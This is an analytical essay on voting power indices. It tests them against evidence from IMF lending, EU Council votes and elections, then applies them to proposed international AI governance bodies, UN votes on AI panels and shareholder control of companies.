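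If Stone is right, American influence should be strong for some borrowers and weak for others. A power index can't predict this difference, because the voting rule is the same for every loan. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), Stone looked at the policy conditions attached to IMF loans between 1992 and 2002. American influence reduced the conditions, but only for countries that were important to the United States and vulnerable enough to ask for its help. In most cases, the IMF's staff had wide discretion.

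Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, in *IMF programs* (2005), examined which countries received IMF loans, and how large the loans were, in five-year periods from 1975 to 2000. Loans were larger and more frequent for countries with a larger quota or more nationals on the IMF's professional staff. The same was true of countries that traded more with the United States and the main western European members, or voted with them more often at the United Nations.

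The result for quotas has a simpler explanation than voting power. The IMF uses quotas to decide how much a country can borrow, so larger quotas would lead to larger loans even if nobody ever voted. Most borrowers also have too few votes to affect a decision about their own loan. The result for staff is more interesting because employees have no votes. It could mean that they favour their own countries, or just that they know how to put together a successful application.

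The evidence on closeness to the United States is stronger because it comes from several kinds of data. *Independent Actor or Agent?* (Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen, 2007) examines 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. In these letters, governments set out the policies they promise in return for a loan. Governments that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly got fewer conditions, especially before elections. This matches the finding that elected members of the UN Security Council got IMF programmes more often and with fewer conditions.

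None of these studies observed American officials intervening, and countries that vote with the United States may differ from others in ways that make them better borrowers. But the pattern is hard to explain with the voting rule. Loans need only a simple majority, so the United States can't veto them, and its 16.5% of the votes has the same weight whether or not the borrower is an ally.

American officials also press the IMF in public. In his October 2026 statement, Bessent called on the IMF to examine how exchange rates and other countries' policies cause trade imbalances, and warned that it would otherwise "risk being sidelined". He also wanted it to freeze or cut its Executive Board's budget and salaries. These demands matter even without a vote because the IMF needs American money and cooperation, and Bessent reminded its members in the same statement that the quota increase was still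 waiting for Congress.

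## Are the indices wrong, or do they answer a different question?

American influence over IMF loans varies from borrower to borrower, although the voting rule stays the same. This variation would refute a theory that predicted loans from the voting rule. Most scholars who calculate power indices deny that they are making such predictions, and their critics reply that an index has little value if no evidence could refute it.

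### Can anything refute an index?

The economist Max Albert (2003) argued in *The Voting Power Approach* that the theory of power indices neither predicts nor explains anything. He called it a branch of probability theory that "can safely be ignored by political scientists". He also rejected the *principle of insufficient reason* on which it relies, which treats possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them.

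Dennis Leech, who calculated many of the IMF indices, replied in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (2003) that some findings need no theory of behaviour. His example is the group of IMF members that elected a Spanish director. Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. A majority was 46,495. Any two of the three large members could reach it, but even Spain and all five Central American countries together had only 40,040. No voting record could therefore contradict the findings that the five could never affect a majority vote in their own group and that Spain, Venezuela and Mexico were equally powerful.

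Albert's objection to the numbers is stronger in less clear-cut cases, such as the American share of power in the IMF. List (2003), in *The voting power approach*, agreed that evidence could not falsify the theory, but considered it a useful theory of measurement. An index of income inequality makes no predictions either, but economists need one to say whether inequality has risen, and they can criticise it for measuring the wrong thing.

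Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in a reply also called *The voting power approach*, would not concede even that much. They argued that an arithmetical truth can lead to a prediction. If two philosophers join two others, there will be four, provided that no one dies or is born in the meantime. In the same way, they had predicted in 2001 that the Treaty of Nice would leave an enlarged EU Council gridlocked, because its ability to act would be so low.

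The Council used the Nice rule from 2004 to 2014 and kept passing laws, most of them unanimously. Felsenthal and Machover could answer that diplomacy overcame the obstacle. But if diplomacy can make up for any fall in the Council's ability to act, it's hard to see what would have counted against the prediction. The example of the philosophers has the same problem, since the arithmetic predicts four only if nothing else happens in the tower.

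Albert's objection to the principle of insufficient reason is harder to answer. Suppose 20 people are about to vote and we know nothing about them. We could treat all 1,048,576 ways of dividing them into yes and no camps as equally likely, which makes the chance of a unanimous yes about one in a million. Or we could treat every number of yes votes from 0 to 20 as equally likely, which makes it 1 in 21. Albert called the choice a matter of taste.

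Felsenthal and Machover found the second assumption absurd, because a 10–10 split can happen in 184,756 ways and a unanimous yes in only one. They thought nobody would offer the same odds on both. But a bettor who suspected that some proposals appeal to nearly everyone should put the chance of a unanimous yes far above one in a million. The two assumptions underlie the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, so Albert had reached the old disagreement between the indices by another route, and not knowing how people will vote isn't enough to settle it.

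### Coalitions that could never form

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis had already attacked the indices for ignoring what governments want. In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), they imagined a council of seven governments with one vote each, where a proposal needs five votes to pass. The governments are ordered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most.

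There are 21 groups of exactly five governments, and an ordinary index counts them all, so each government gets a seventh of the power. But if governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 all prefer a proposal to the current policy, so does government 5, which stands between 4 and 6, and it will vote yes too. Garrett and Tsebelis therefore counted only groups without gaps, which leaves 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7.

Felsenthal and Machover replied in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that, if power means influence, the same condition should apply to the opponents. If everyone votes for the nearer option, the supporters are at one end of the line and the opponents at the other. The group 2–6 would leave governments 1 and 7 opposing the proposal from opposite ends, so it can't form either.

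| Government | Voting rule alone | No gaps among supporters | No gaps among supporters or opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 (each) | 14.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 2 and 6 (each) | 14.3% | 13.3% | 10% |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 14.3% | 20% | 20% |

The correction changes the figures but does not undermine Garrett and Tsebelis's main point that governments in the middle matter more. They thought the indices underrated centrist governments, such as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and overrated those with extreme positions, especially the United Kingdom, which had as many votes as Germany. The index based on governments' positions in expert surveys later gave the United Kingdom a low score because its position was extreme.

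They also objected that the indices ignore procedure, especially the power to make proposals that are hard to amend. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), they concluded that no refinement of the indices could solve either problem, and that researchers should model the legislative process as a game instead.

Felsenthal and Machover answered that preferences are too changeable to build into a constitution. Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing and close together on something else. They said that people designing a voting rule should work behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who will hold office or what they will want. Leech added that if preferences did count, France might get fewer votes because it often sides with Germany, and Britain more because it is independent.

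This is a good defence of using indices to judge rules, but it gives up most of the claim that they predict decisions. It also leaves open what to assume behind the veil. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, raised a problem like Albert's. If one assumes that every future state is equally likely, the results depend on how one divides the future into states. Designers who don't know next year's governments may still know something about how voters generally behave.

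### Do large electorates behave like tossed coins?

The square-root law depends on a claim of this kind, that elections are much closer, in percentage terms, in large countries than in small ones.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on real elections. In a vote between two parties with *n* voters, one voter's chance of being decisive is approximately

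$$\frac{f(0.5)}{n}$$

where *f*(0.5) is the probability density of one party's vote share at exactly one half, or roughly how often results come out close to a tie. If everyone tosses a coin, vote shares bunch ever more tightly around 50% as the electorate grows. Then *f*(0.5) grows with √*n*, and the chance of being decisive falls as 1/√*n*. If large and small electorates produce equally lopsided results, *f*(0.5) stays the same and the chance falls as 1/*n*.

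Gelman and colleagues took the winning margin in each American state at every presidential election from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve of the form *cn*^α, where *n* is the number of voters in the state. α would be −0.5 if people voted by tossing coins, and 0 if closeness were unrelated to size. The best fit was −0.16. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its typical margin would be 84% narrower than Vermont's under coin tossing, but it is 44% narrower on the fitted curve.

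They repeated the analysis for American state legislatures, the House of Representatives, the Senate and European national elections. The exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5 in every case, and about −0.1 overall.

This happens because voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole state or country, and a larger electorate doesn't average this out. To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from the presidential results, shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random, and built imaginary states out of them. With regional and national swings gone, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin tossing predicts.

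Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, show that real elections are close far less often than coin tossing predicts. Of about 20,000 contested elections to the House of Representatives over a century, some 500, or 2.5%, had a margin of less than 1,000 votes. If a district's 200,000 voters all tossed coins, the margin would be that small about 97% of the time.

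These results undermine John Banzhaf's 1968 claim that the Electoral College favours voters in large states. Using forecasts available two months before each presidential election from 1952 to 1992, Gelman and his co-authors found that a voter's chance of deciding the result barely depended on state size, though voters in the very smallest states had a slight advantage.

They also undermine the square-root law. If margins shrink with the 0.1 power of the electorate, a fair distribution of power would follow the 0.9 power of population, close to proportionality. Germany would then need 122 times Malta's power, rather than the 14.4 times that the square-root law gives. The table shows one citizen's influence under the EU's double majority by each standard, with a German's influence set at 1. It uses the same Banzhaf figures as before.

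| Citizen of | Square-root law | 0.9 power |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Poland | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Czech Republic | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Malta | 1.9 | 16 |

The disadvantage that Poland complained of in 2007 disappears, and the Maltese advantage becomes enormous.

Leech had defended counting all combinations of votes equally as a matter of rights, since every member may vote either way. Gelman and colleagues replied that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, it can make neighbours more likely to vote alike. They didn't object to general rules that ignore current politics, and noted that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are lopsided. But they thought a general rule should be right on average. I find this convincing, because designers behind the veil of ignorance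 should know about a pattern that appears in every kind of election Gelman and colleagues studied.

Later theory suggests the law is fragile. *Mostly Sunny* (Kurz, Maaser and colleagues, 2018) reports that square-root weights are best if citizens' opinions are independent, but proportional weights are best once opinions within a country are even mildly correlated.

The title *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* is nevertheless too broad for the paper's data, which all come from elections with many voters, not votes by ministers. Gelman and colleagues assumed that a state's power in the upper body is proportional to its votes. They checked this for the Electoral College, where it holds to within 10% for every state if the states vote by coin toss. It fails in the IMF, where coin-toss voting gives the United States a much larger share of the power than of the votes. They also set aside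 the Shapley-Shubik index, treating it as a measure of how members divide the spoils.

Their earlier paper acknowledges that a voter with 2 votes can be powerless beside voters with 12, 9 and 6, but considers such cases less interesting because they arise mainly in very small bodies. But governments often meet in very small bodies. The election data don't change the finding that Luxembourg was a dummy on Commission proposals, and they don't show whether ministers vote independently of one another.

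### Trading votes in a chat room

A paper with an almost opposite title, *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, reports an experiment that tested the indices on people who could bargain in supervised online chat rooms. Geller, Mustard and Shahwan (2013), in *Focused power*, describe a later version: six people with different numbers of votes divide a fixed sum of money by majority rule, and each person's earnings are the measure of their power. The chat rooms and the way of choosing subjects were meant to remove friendship, reputation and other outside influences, leaving mainly the trading of votes.

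Two standard indices, the Shapley-Shubik and the Banzhaf, reflected the power that the experimenters measured. Other indices and the subjects' shares of the votes did not. This is evidence that people can learn through bargaining, without calculating anything, that a vote is worth more or less than it looks.

The result doesn't contradict the election study, where voters can't bargain and have no money to divide. The Shapley-Shubik index is best suited to dividing money. The Banzhaf index's success is more surprising, but the two indices often nearly agree in small groups, as they did for the six-member Council of 1958, so the experiment may not be enough to distinguish them.

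Removing the influences that a priori indices leave out is the experiment's main strength and also its main limit, because a good fit is little evidence about places where those influences remain. A minister has to think about allies, voters at home and next month's negotiations, and many laws can't be divided the way a sum of money can. The 2013 version also studied *focal points*, obvious divisions that people tend to settle on, which can pull a bargain away from the division an index suggests. Kurz and colleagues call the support from these experiments tentative. They also cite a 2008 experiment by Maria Montero and others in which an existing member gained power when a new member joined, as Luxembourg had when Greece joined.

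### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry asked in a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He divided success into *luck*, the chance of getting what you want without doing anything, and *decisiveness*, how much your own action adds to that chance. If every member of a council votes by coin toss, each has 50% luck. On that assumption, France in 1958 would have been on the winning side 65.6% of the time, with 15.6 points coming from decisiveness, while Luxembourg's decisiveness was zero. Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick", but Felsenthal and Machover point out that his decisiveness is the same as Lionel Penrose's original measure, which is half the Banzhaf index.

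Real governments don't have equal luck, since some usually want what the others want. Building on Barry's idea, the political scientist Keith Dowding defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other people want (quoted in *Power and luck*, 2012). Power in this sense stays the same when the others change their minds, although luck and decisiveness change. By this definition, government 4 in the line of seven owes its advantage to where the others happen to stand, and would lose it if they moved. That supports leaving preferences out of an index. But averaging over possible worlds still requires a view of how likely each world is, and the definition doesn't give those probabilities.

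Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler took the case against including preferences in power indices furthest, in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005). They regard power as a general ability, like being soluble. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and a voter's power likewise lies in the options the rules provide, regardless of what anyone wants to do with them.

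Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, agreed that power is an ability but argued that it depends partly on preferences. My ability to bring something about depends on how others will respond, which depends on what they want and what they think I want. They gave the example of Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya. Foreign governments' beliefs about what he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts affected what his oil money could buy, and his options changed when he changed his mind and the United States responded.

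They also questioned the distinction between being unable and being unwilling. Braham and Holler would remove "take the lift" from the options of a person with a phobia of lifts, but not from those of someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Strong dislike shades into phobia, so Napel and Widgrén saw no natural place to draw the line. And even if power is an ability, as solubility is, it comes in degrees, just as some salts are more soluble than others. Measuring how much power somebody has means deciding how much weight to give each situation, and they would give none to those that could never arise.

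The gap between the two sides is smaller than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that the traditional indices suit a referendum with millions of voters, where nobody can outguess the others, and may be a useful first approximation elsewhere. They also reject any index that scores members simply by how satisfied they are with the results, since that would count luck as power. The *strategic power index*, which Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend, is open to this criticism. It compares the average distance between what member *i* wants and what the council decides, Δᵢ, with the same distance for a dummy, Δ_d:

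$$\Psi_i = \frac{\Delta_d - \Delta_i}{\Delta_d}$$

Felsenthal and Machover worked out what this index becomes when we know nothing about anyone's preferences. They assumed that the possible policies form a perfectly symmetrical shape, such as a circle, and that each member's favourite policy, the proposal and the current policy are all random. Each member is then equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and the index equals the Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant. In this case the two indices rank the members identically, even though only one of them includes preferences. If the policies lie on a line instead, members near the middle behave differently from those at the ends, and the indices are no longer equivalent.

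### When an index can serve as a prediction

That a member is a dummy or has a veto follows from the rule alone, and holds however the members behave. The size of an a priori index is a prediction about influence only if:

- the vote really decides the matter, so that no earlier agreement or later approval does;
- no member can get much of what it wants by acting outside the body, or change other votes with money or threats from outside;
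- the members' positions vary enough between issues that nobody is usually in the middle or usually isolated;
- the assumption about the other votes fits the record, which for the Banzhaf index means independent and evenly balanced votes, and for the Shapley-Shubik index means support that varies widely from one proposal to the next;
- the prediction is about an average over many decisions, since Napel warns that a priori power may be little help in predicting a particular one;
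- in the case of a predicted share of money, the members can bargain over the division and keep to their deals.

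## What would the indices say about votes on AI?

Researchers have drafted plans for several international bodies that would vote on AI, but none exists yet. The designers don't know who will govern the member countries or what those governments will want, so they really are behind the veil of ignorance that Felsenthal and Machover recommended, and the voting rule is almost all there is to analyse. The Council of the EU and the UN General Assembly have already voted on AI, and their members' positions are partly known.

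### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes an unusually concrete proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and its allies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought says the specifics are almost certainly wrong and offers them so that others can criticise them.

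The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

Votes would follow equity, except that companies would get none. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders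 (six of the nine).

Forethought did not calculate any power indices, so I worked out the figures here from its rules. I assumed that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of 1.875% each.

On ordinary decisions, the United States is a dictator and everyone else is a dummy under any index, so it matters a great deal which decisions count as ordinary. Under the draft treaty in the note's appendix, a member would need the project's approval to train a large model of its own, and such approvals aren't on the list of major decisions. If they are ordinary, the United States could reject a request from Japan or Germany by itself.

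The proposal is named after Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5%, the share that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously.

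### Who checks the United States?

Suppose first that only the founders vote on a major decision. The United States has 52 of their 67 votes, or 77.6%, so it meets the two-thirds test alone, and the other founders cannot meet it without the United States. When the other test is also applied, a proposal passes if the United States and at least five of the other eight founders support it.

If the nine founders line up in random order, the United States is pivotal when at least five others come before it, which means it is in one of the last four places. It is equally likely to be in any place, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 4/9, or 44.4%. For the Banzhaf index, 93 of the 256 possible groupings of the other eight founders have five or more members, so the United States has 93 swings. Each other founder has a swing only when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven are in favour,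 which can happen in 35 ways. The normalised Banzhaf index of the United States is therefore 93/(93 + 8 × 35), or 24.9%.

As in the IMF's 85% decisions, the index gives a member with a veto a score far below its share of the votes. But the United States would find it much easier to pass proposals here. Its power to start action, as Coleman defines it, is 22%, compared with 0.001% under the IMF's rule.

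Any four of the eight smaller founders could block a major decision. The Five Eyes and the chip group each include four of them, so either group could block by itself, and the United States would always need at least one country from each.

If the other 33% of the equity also carries votes and its holders vote as one bloc, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds. If even one founder is missing, the proposal also needs the bloc. The table shows both cases, and the results without the founders' test.

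| Decision and voters | United States | Each other founder | Bloc of other holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Major, only founders vote | 44.4% / 24.9% | 6.9% / 9.4% | – |
| Major, the other 33% votes as a bloc | 34.4% / 19.8% | 5.3% / 7.6% | 23.3% / 19.4% |
| Major, no founders' test, only founders vote | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | – |
| Major, no founders' test, the other 33% votes as a bloc | 51.1% / 49.4% | 1.1% / 0.2% | 40.0% / 49.0% |

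*Each cell gives the Shapley-Shubik index, then the normalised Banzhaf index.*

The last two rows matter because the draft treaty leaves out the founders' test, although the note's summary includes it. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share, so if only the founders voted, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

The bloc of 33% probably overstates outsiders' votes. Countries in good standing needn't be members, and a seat on the project's board requires more than 1% of the investment, so their 10% may carry no votes. In that case, if other governments bought no more than 11 of the 23 percentage points for sale, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. If they bought all 23, a major decision would need 60 of the 90 votes, and the United States with any five founders would have 61.4. A government that bought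 shares would be a dummy on every decision, major or ordinary, much as Luxembourg was on Commission proposals in 1958, and the only real check on the United States would be the number of founders who agreed.

Even if all 33% did carry votes, the bloc's power would come from voting together. If the same votes were spread over 33 countries with 1% each, and each country voted by coin toss, the chance that they would fail to supply the votes that the United States and five founders lack would be only about 1 in 30,000.

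The rule would have the opposite effect if "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all the equity, sold or unsold. The founders' 67% would only just meet that threshold on the day the project opens, so each of the nine, including New Zealand, would have a veto. The IMF's rules avoid this ambiguity by specifying which votes count. A treaty for an AGI project would need to do the same, because the wording could determine whether the United States is a dictator or has the same voting power as each of the other eight founders.

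Forethought also proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on equity. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. Under this rule, the United States would have no veto, because any six of the other eight founders could unlock the models without it. Each founder's Shapley-Shubik index would be one ninth.

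The note advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. Within the project itself, the indices suggest that the eight would lose a little power by always voting together. They and the United States would then each be indispensable, and the eight's joint Shapley-Shubik index would fall from 55.6% to 50%. But the note recommends the coalition for its bargaining power, which the eight would need most while the founders were still settling the weights and quotas. The indices don't cover that negotiation, because they are calculated from the finished rule.

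### Two drafts of a treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has been involved in two draft treaties with quite different voting rules.

One proposal is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article III of the proposal would create an agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The council would have the same make-up as the Security Council, but with one vote per member and no vetoes. Most decisions would need a majority, and appointing or recalling the agency's head would need two-thirds.

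The other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is by MIRI's technical governance team. It gives the council only two members at first, the United States and China. Both must agree before the council can act, and either can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The table compares the two drafts with the Security Council.

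| Body | Yes votes needed | US Shapley-Shubik | US Banzhaf | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15, with all 5 permanent members | 19.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 15-member council, most decisions | 8 of 15 | 6.7% | 20.9% | 50% |
| 15-member council, choosing its head | 10 of 15 | 6.7% | 12.2% | 15.1% |
| US–China council | 2 of 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the United States went from having a veto on the Security Council to having none on the 15-member council, its Shapley-Shubik index would fall by two thirds but its Banzhaf index would quadruple. As with the two-vote veto, the Banzhaf index rises because no other country could block a proposal alone. But a government that mainly fears being outvoted would care about its own power to block, which would drop from 100% to 20.9%.

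The yes-or-no calculation also leaves out the quorum. The 15-member council could act only if ten members attended, so six members could block any decision by staying away, whereas blocking it by voting no would take eight. The five permanent members would need just one ally to do this, which would restore some of the power they lose without a veto.

The two drafts also differ on emergencies. Both let the agency's head immediately tighten the limits on AI training for 30 days. After that, a majority of the 15-member council could keep the tighter limits in force, whereas in the two-member council either China or the United States could end them.

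According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council would confirm violations and could then call for sanctions or require a country to give up hardware. If confirming a violation needs consensus, the two-member rule would let either country block a finding against itself, as permanent members of the Security Council can. The draft therefore has the United States and China check each other with their own intelligence services. Each could also withdraw with 12 months' notice.

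Other countries would join the treaty without a vote on the council, but its limits on training would bind them too. No party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that go into training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country's inspectors could block a French laboratory's run.

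Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI, and say that fewer parties make the agreement easier to change. The arithmetic supports the second argument, since under unanimity the ability to act halves with every new member. It would fall from 25% to 3.1% if the other three permanent members of the Security Council joined.

The 15-member draft spreads power more evenly, but the United States and China would have to agree to join a body where others could outvote them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey, describes a similar problem at the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. The United States wanted weighted voting there, didn't get it, and never joined. An index compares only the members of a body, so it doesn't measure how much influence the body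 loses when its most important potential member stays out.

### The EU's AI Act

Negotiators from the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, but the Council still had to approve it. Briganti (2024) reported for the Italian news agency ANSA that France, with support from Italy and Germany, objected in particular to the rules on foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. France and Germany feared that the rules would hold back their own AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*. Austria had separate objections about data protection.

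France, Germany and Italy still needed a fourth state to block the Act, and Austria was the obvious candidate. If all three had voted no, the Act would have needed the support of all the other 24 states to pass. Any one of those 24 could then have blocked it, so Malta would have had the same voting power as Spain.

Germany's decision to support the text broke up this potential minority. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced the decision on 30 January 2024, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the threat of a block had lessened considerably. France, Italy and Austria together have only about 30% of the EU's people, and a blocking minority needs about 35%, so without Germany they would have needed Spain or Poland, or two medium-sized states.

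This a posteriori calculation explains the course of the talks better than Germany's a priori index can, but it still describes only what could have happened. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* listed all four states as having reservations. However, PYMNTS noted that Italy had not said how it would vote, and a government with reservations may never intend to vote no.

The 27 ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February, and the ministers did the same on 21 May (Agence Europe, *EU Council officially adopts AI Act*, 2024). No state has a swing in a 27–0 vote, and the Act would still have passed if any three states had changed sides. Judged by the final vote alone, Germany had no influence, but days before the ambassadors met, its choice may have decided whether a blocking minority was possible.

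It's harder to say what the holdouts gained, because the Council's consensus hides the bargaining, as it usually does. Agence Europe's *AI Act Member States give green light to political agreement* quotes the French finance ministry saying "we have been heard", and mentions a declaration that accompanied the vote. A declaration is a small concession for states that could perhaps have stopped the law. They may have won more before December, while the text was still open, or they may have doubted they would find a fourth vote.

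The Act does bind people, including many who had no say in the Council. A&O Shearman's *Council approves EU AI Act* (2024) explains that it covers systems and general-purpose models sold or used in the EU, wherever their provider is based, and that it bans social scoring and AI that manipulates people's behaviour, among other things. An American AI company must comply if it wants European customers, whatever its shareholders or directors vote for. The Council's decision depended on 27 governments and the Parliament, but outside the EU it matters only as far as companies want access to the European market, which no calculation from the Council's voting rule takes into account.

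### The UN's scientific panel

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern the technology. The United States demanded a recorded vote when the panel's members came up for appointment on 12 February 2026. It called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

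The General Assembly appointed the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. To change the result, 58 of the countries in favour would have had to switch sides.

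Each member of the Assembly has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/193, or 0.5%. If every member votes by coin toss, one vote decides the result when the other 192 split evenly, which gives each member a Banzhaf index of about 5.8%. That is slightly more than the 5.2% of a permanent member of the Security Council. By this measure, the United States has a little more influence over the Assembly, where it has just lost by 115 votes, than over the Council, where it can stop any resolution. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is nearly useless because the Council can impose sanctions and the Assembly mostly makes recommendations.

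According to Forethought's survey, powerful states expected smaller ones to outvote them in the Assembly, so they made sure that its resolutions would not be binding. That made equal votes acceptable to them. The February vote did take effect within the UN, since the 40 experts began three-year terms that day and will publish a report every year. But the panel can only assess existing research, and no government or company has to act on its reports. The United States lost the vote but has no new obligation to limit its AI companies.

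A later vote was much closer. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The first figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183, and 183 and 184 countries took part in two other votes at the same session.

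The abstainers could easily have defeated the draft, since 22 more no votes would have produced a tie. An index that allows only yes and no votes leaves out abstention, which a quarter of the participants chose. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and the EU all criticised the draft or voted against it. Together they include eight of the nine countries that would found Forethought's project, where they would hold well over half of the votes. In the committee, the same countries lost to a coalition that included Cuba and Mexico. Kommersant reports that the draft goes to the full Assembly in December, where it will again need only a majority and bind no one outside the UN.

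## What do votes reveal about who controls AI companies?

Shareholder votes usually bind an AI company, unlike votes in the UN General Assembly. A shareholder meeting is a weighted voting game, normally with one vote per share and a simple majority, so voting power indices apply to it directly. Economists also know a good deal about which shareholders control companies in practice, so this is one of the few settings where they can check an index against independent evidence.

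### When a quarter of the votes is enough

Suppose one shareholder has 25% of the votes and 750 others have 0.1% each. If the small shareholders vote by tossing coins, about 375 of them vote yes, and the number is nearly always between 330 and 420. The large shareholder decides the result whenever that number is between 251 and 500, so its Banzhaf index is almost 100% and it is close to a dictator.

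If two other shareholders also have 25% each, the last 25% is spread among small ones, whose votes still cancel out. The original shareholder then decides the result only if the other two large ones disagree, which happens half the time. Each of the three large shareholders has a third of the power.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives the 25% shareholder one third in both situations. When a single large shareholder faces an "ocean" of tiny ones, the index is

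$$\phi = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

where *w* is its share of the votes, up to one half. The large shareholder is equally likely to arrive at any point in the line, and is pivotal only if between one third and two thirds of the others have arrived before it.

### A test on 444 companies

Leech's *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002) tested which index gives the more believable answer. It used the shareholdings above 0.25% in 444 large British companies without a majority owner in 1985 or 1986. These holdings covered 66% of the shares in the median company. Leech calculated each index twice, first assuming that as few shareholders as possible held the remaining shares, then that the shares were spread among infinitely many shareholders.

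He couldn't tell from voting records who had power, because many fund managers avoided voting and put pressure on companies in private. He relied instead on a 1932 study of American corporations by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means. They looked at who won contests for other shareholders' votes, at press reports and at what Wall Street brokers knew. They concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough for working control. The London Stock Exchange's rules treated 30% as a controlling stake.

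Leech therefore expected the largest shareholder's index to be close to 1 almost always for holdings over 30%, often at 20–30%, sometimes at 15–20%, and virtually never below 15%. He also expected it to usually fall as the second-largest holding grew. Four of his companies show the difference between the indices.

| Company | Largest holding | Second-largest holding | Shapley-Shubik, largest holder | Normalised Banzhaf, largest holder |
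|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | 98–100% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | 20–23% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | 93–97% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 36% | 37–55% |

Sun Life's largest shareholder had only small rivals, while Liberty's had a rival of equal size. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index is more than three quarters lower at Liberty than at Sun Life, but its Shapley-Shubik index is almost the same.

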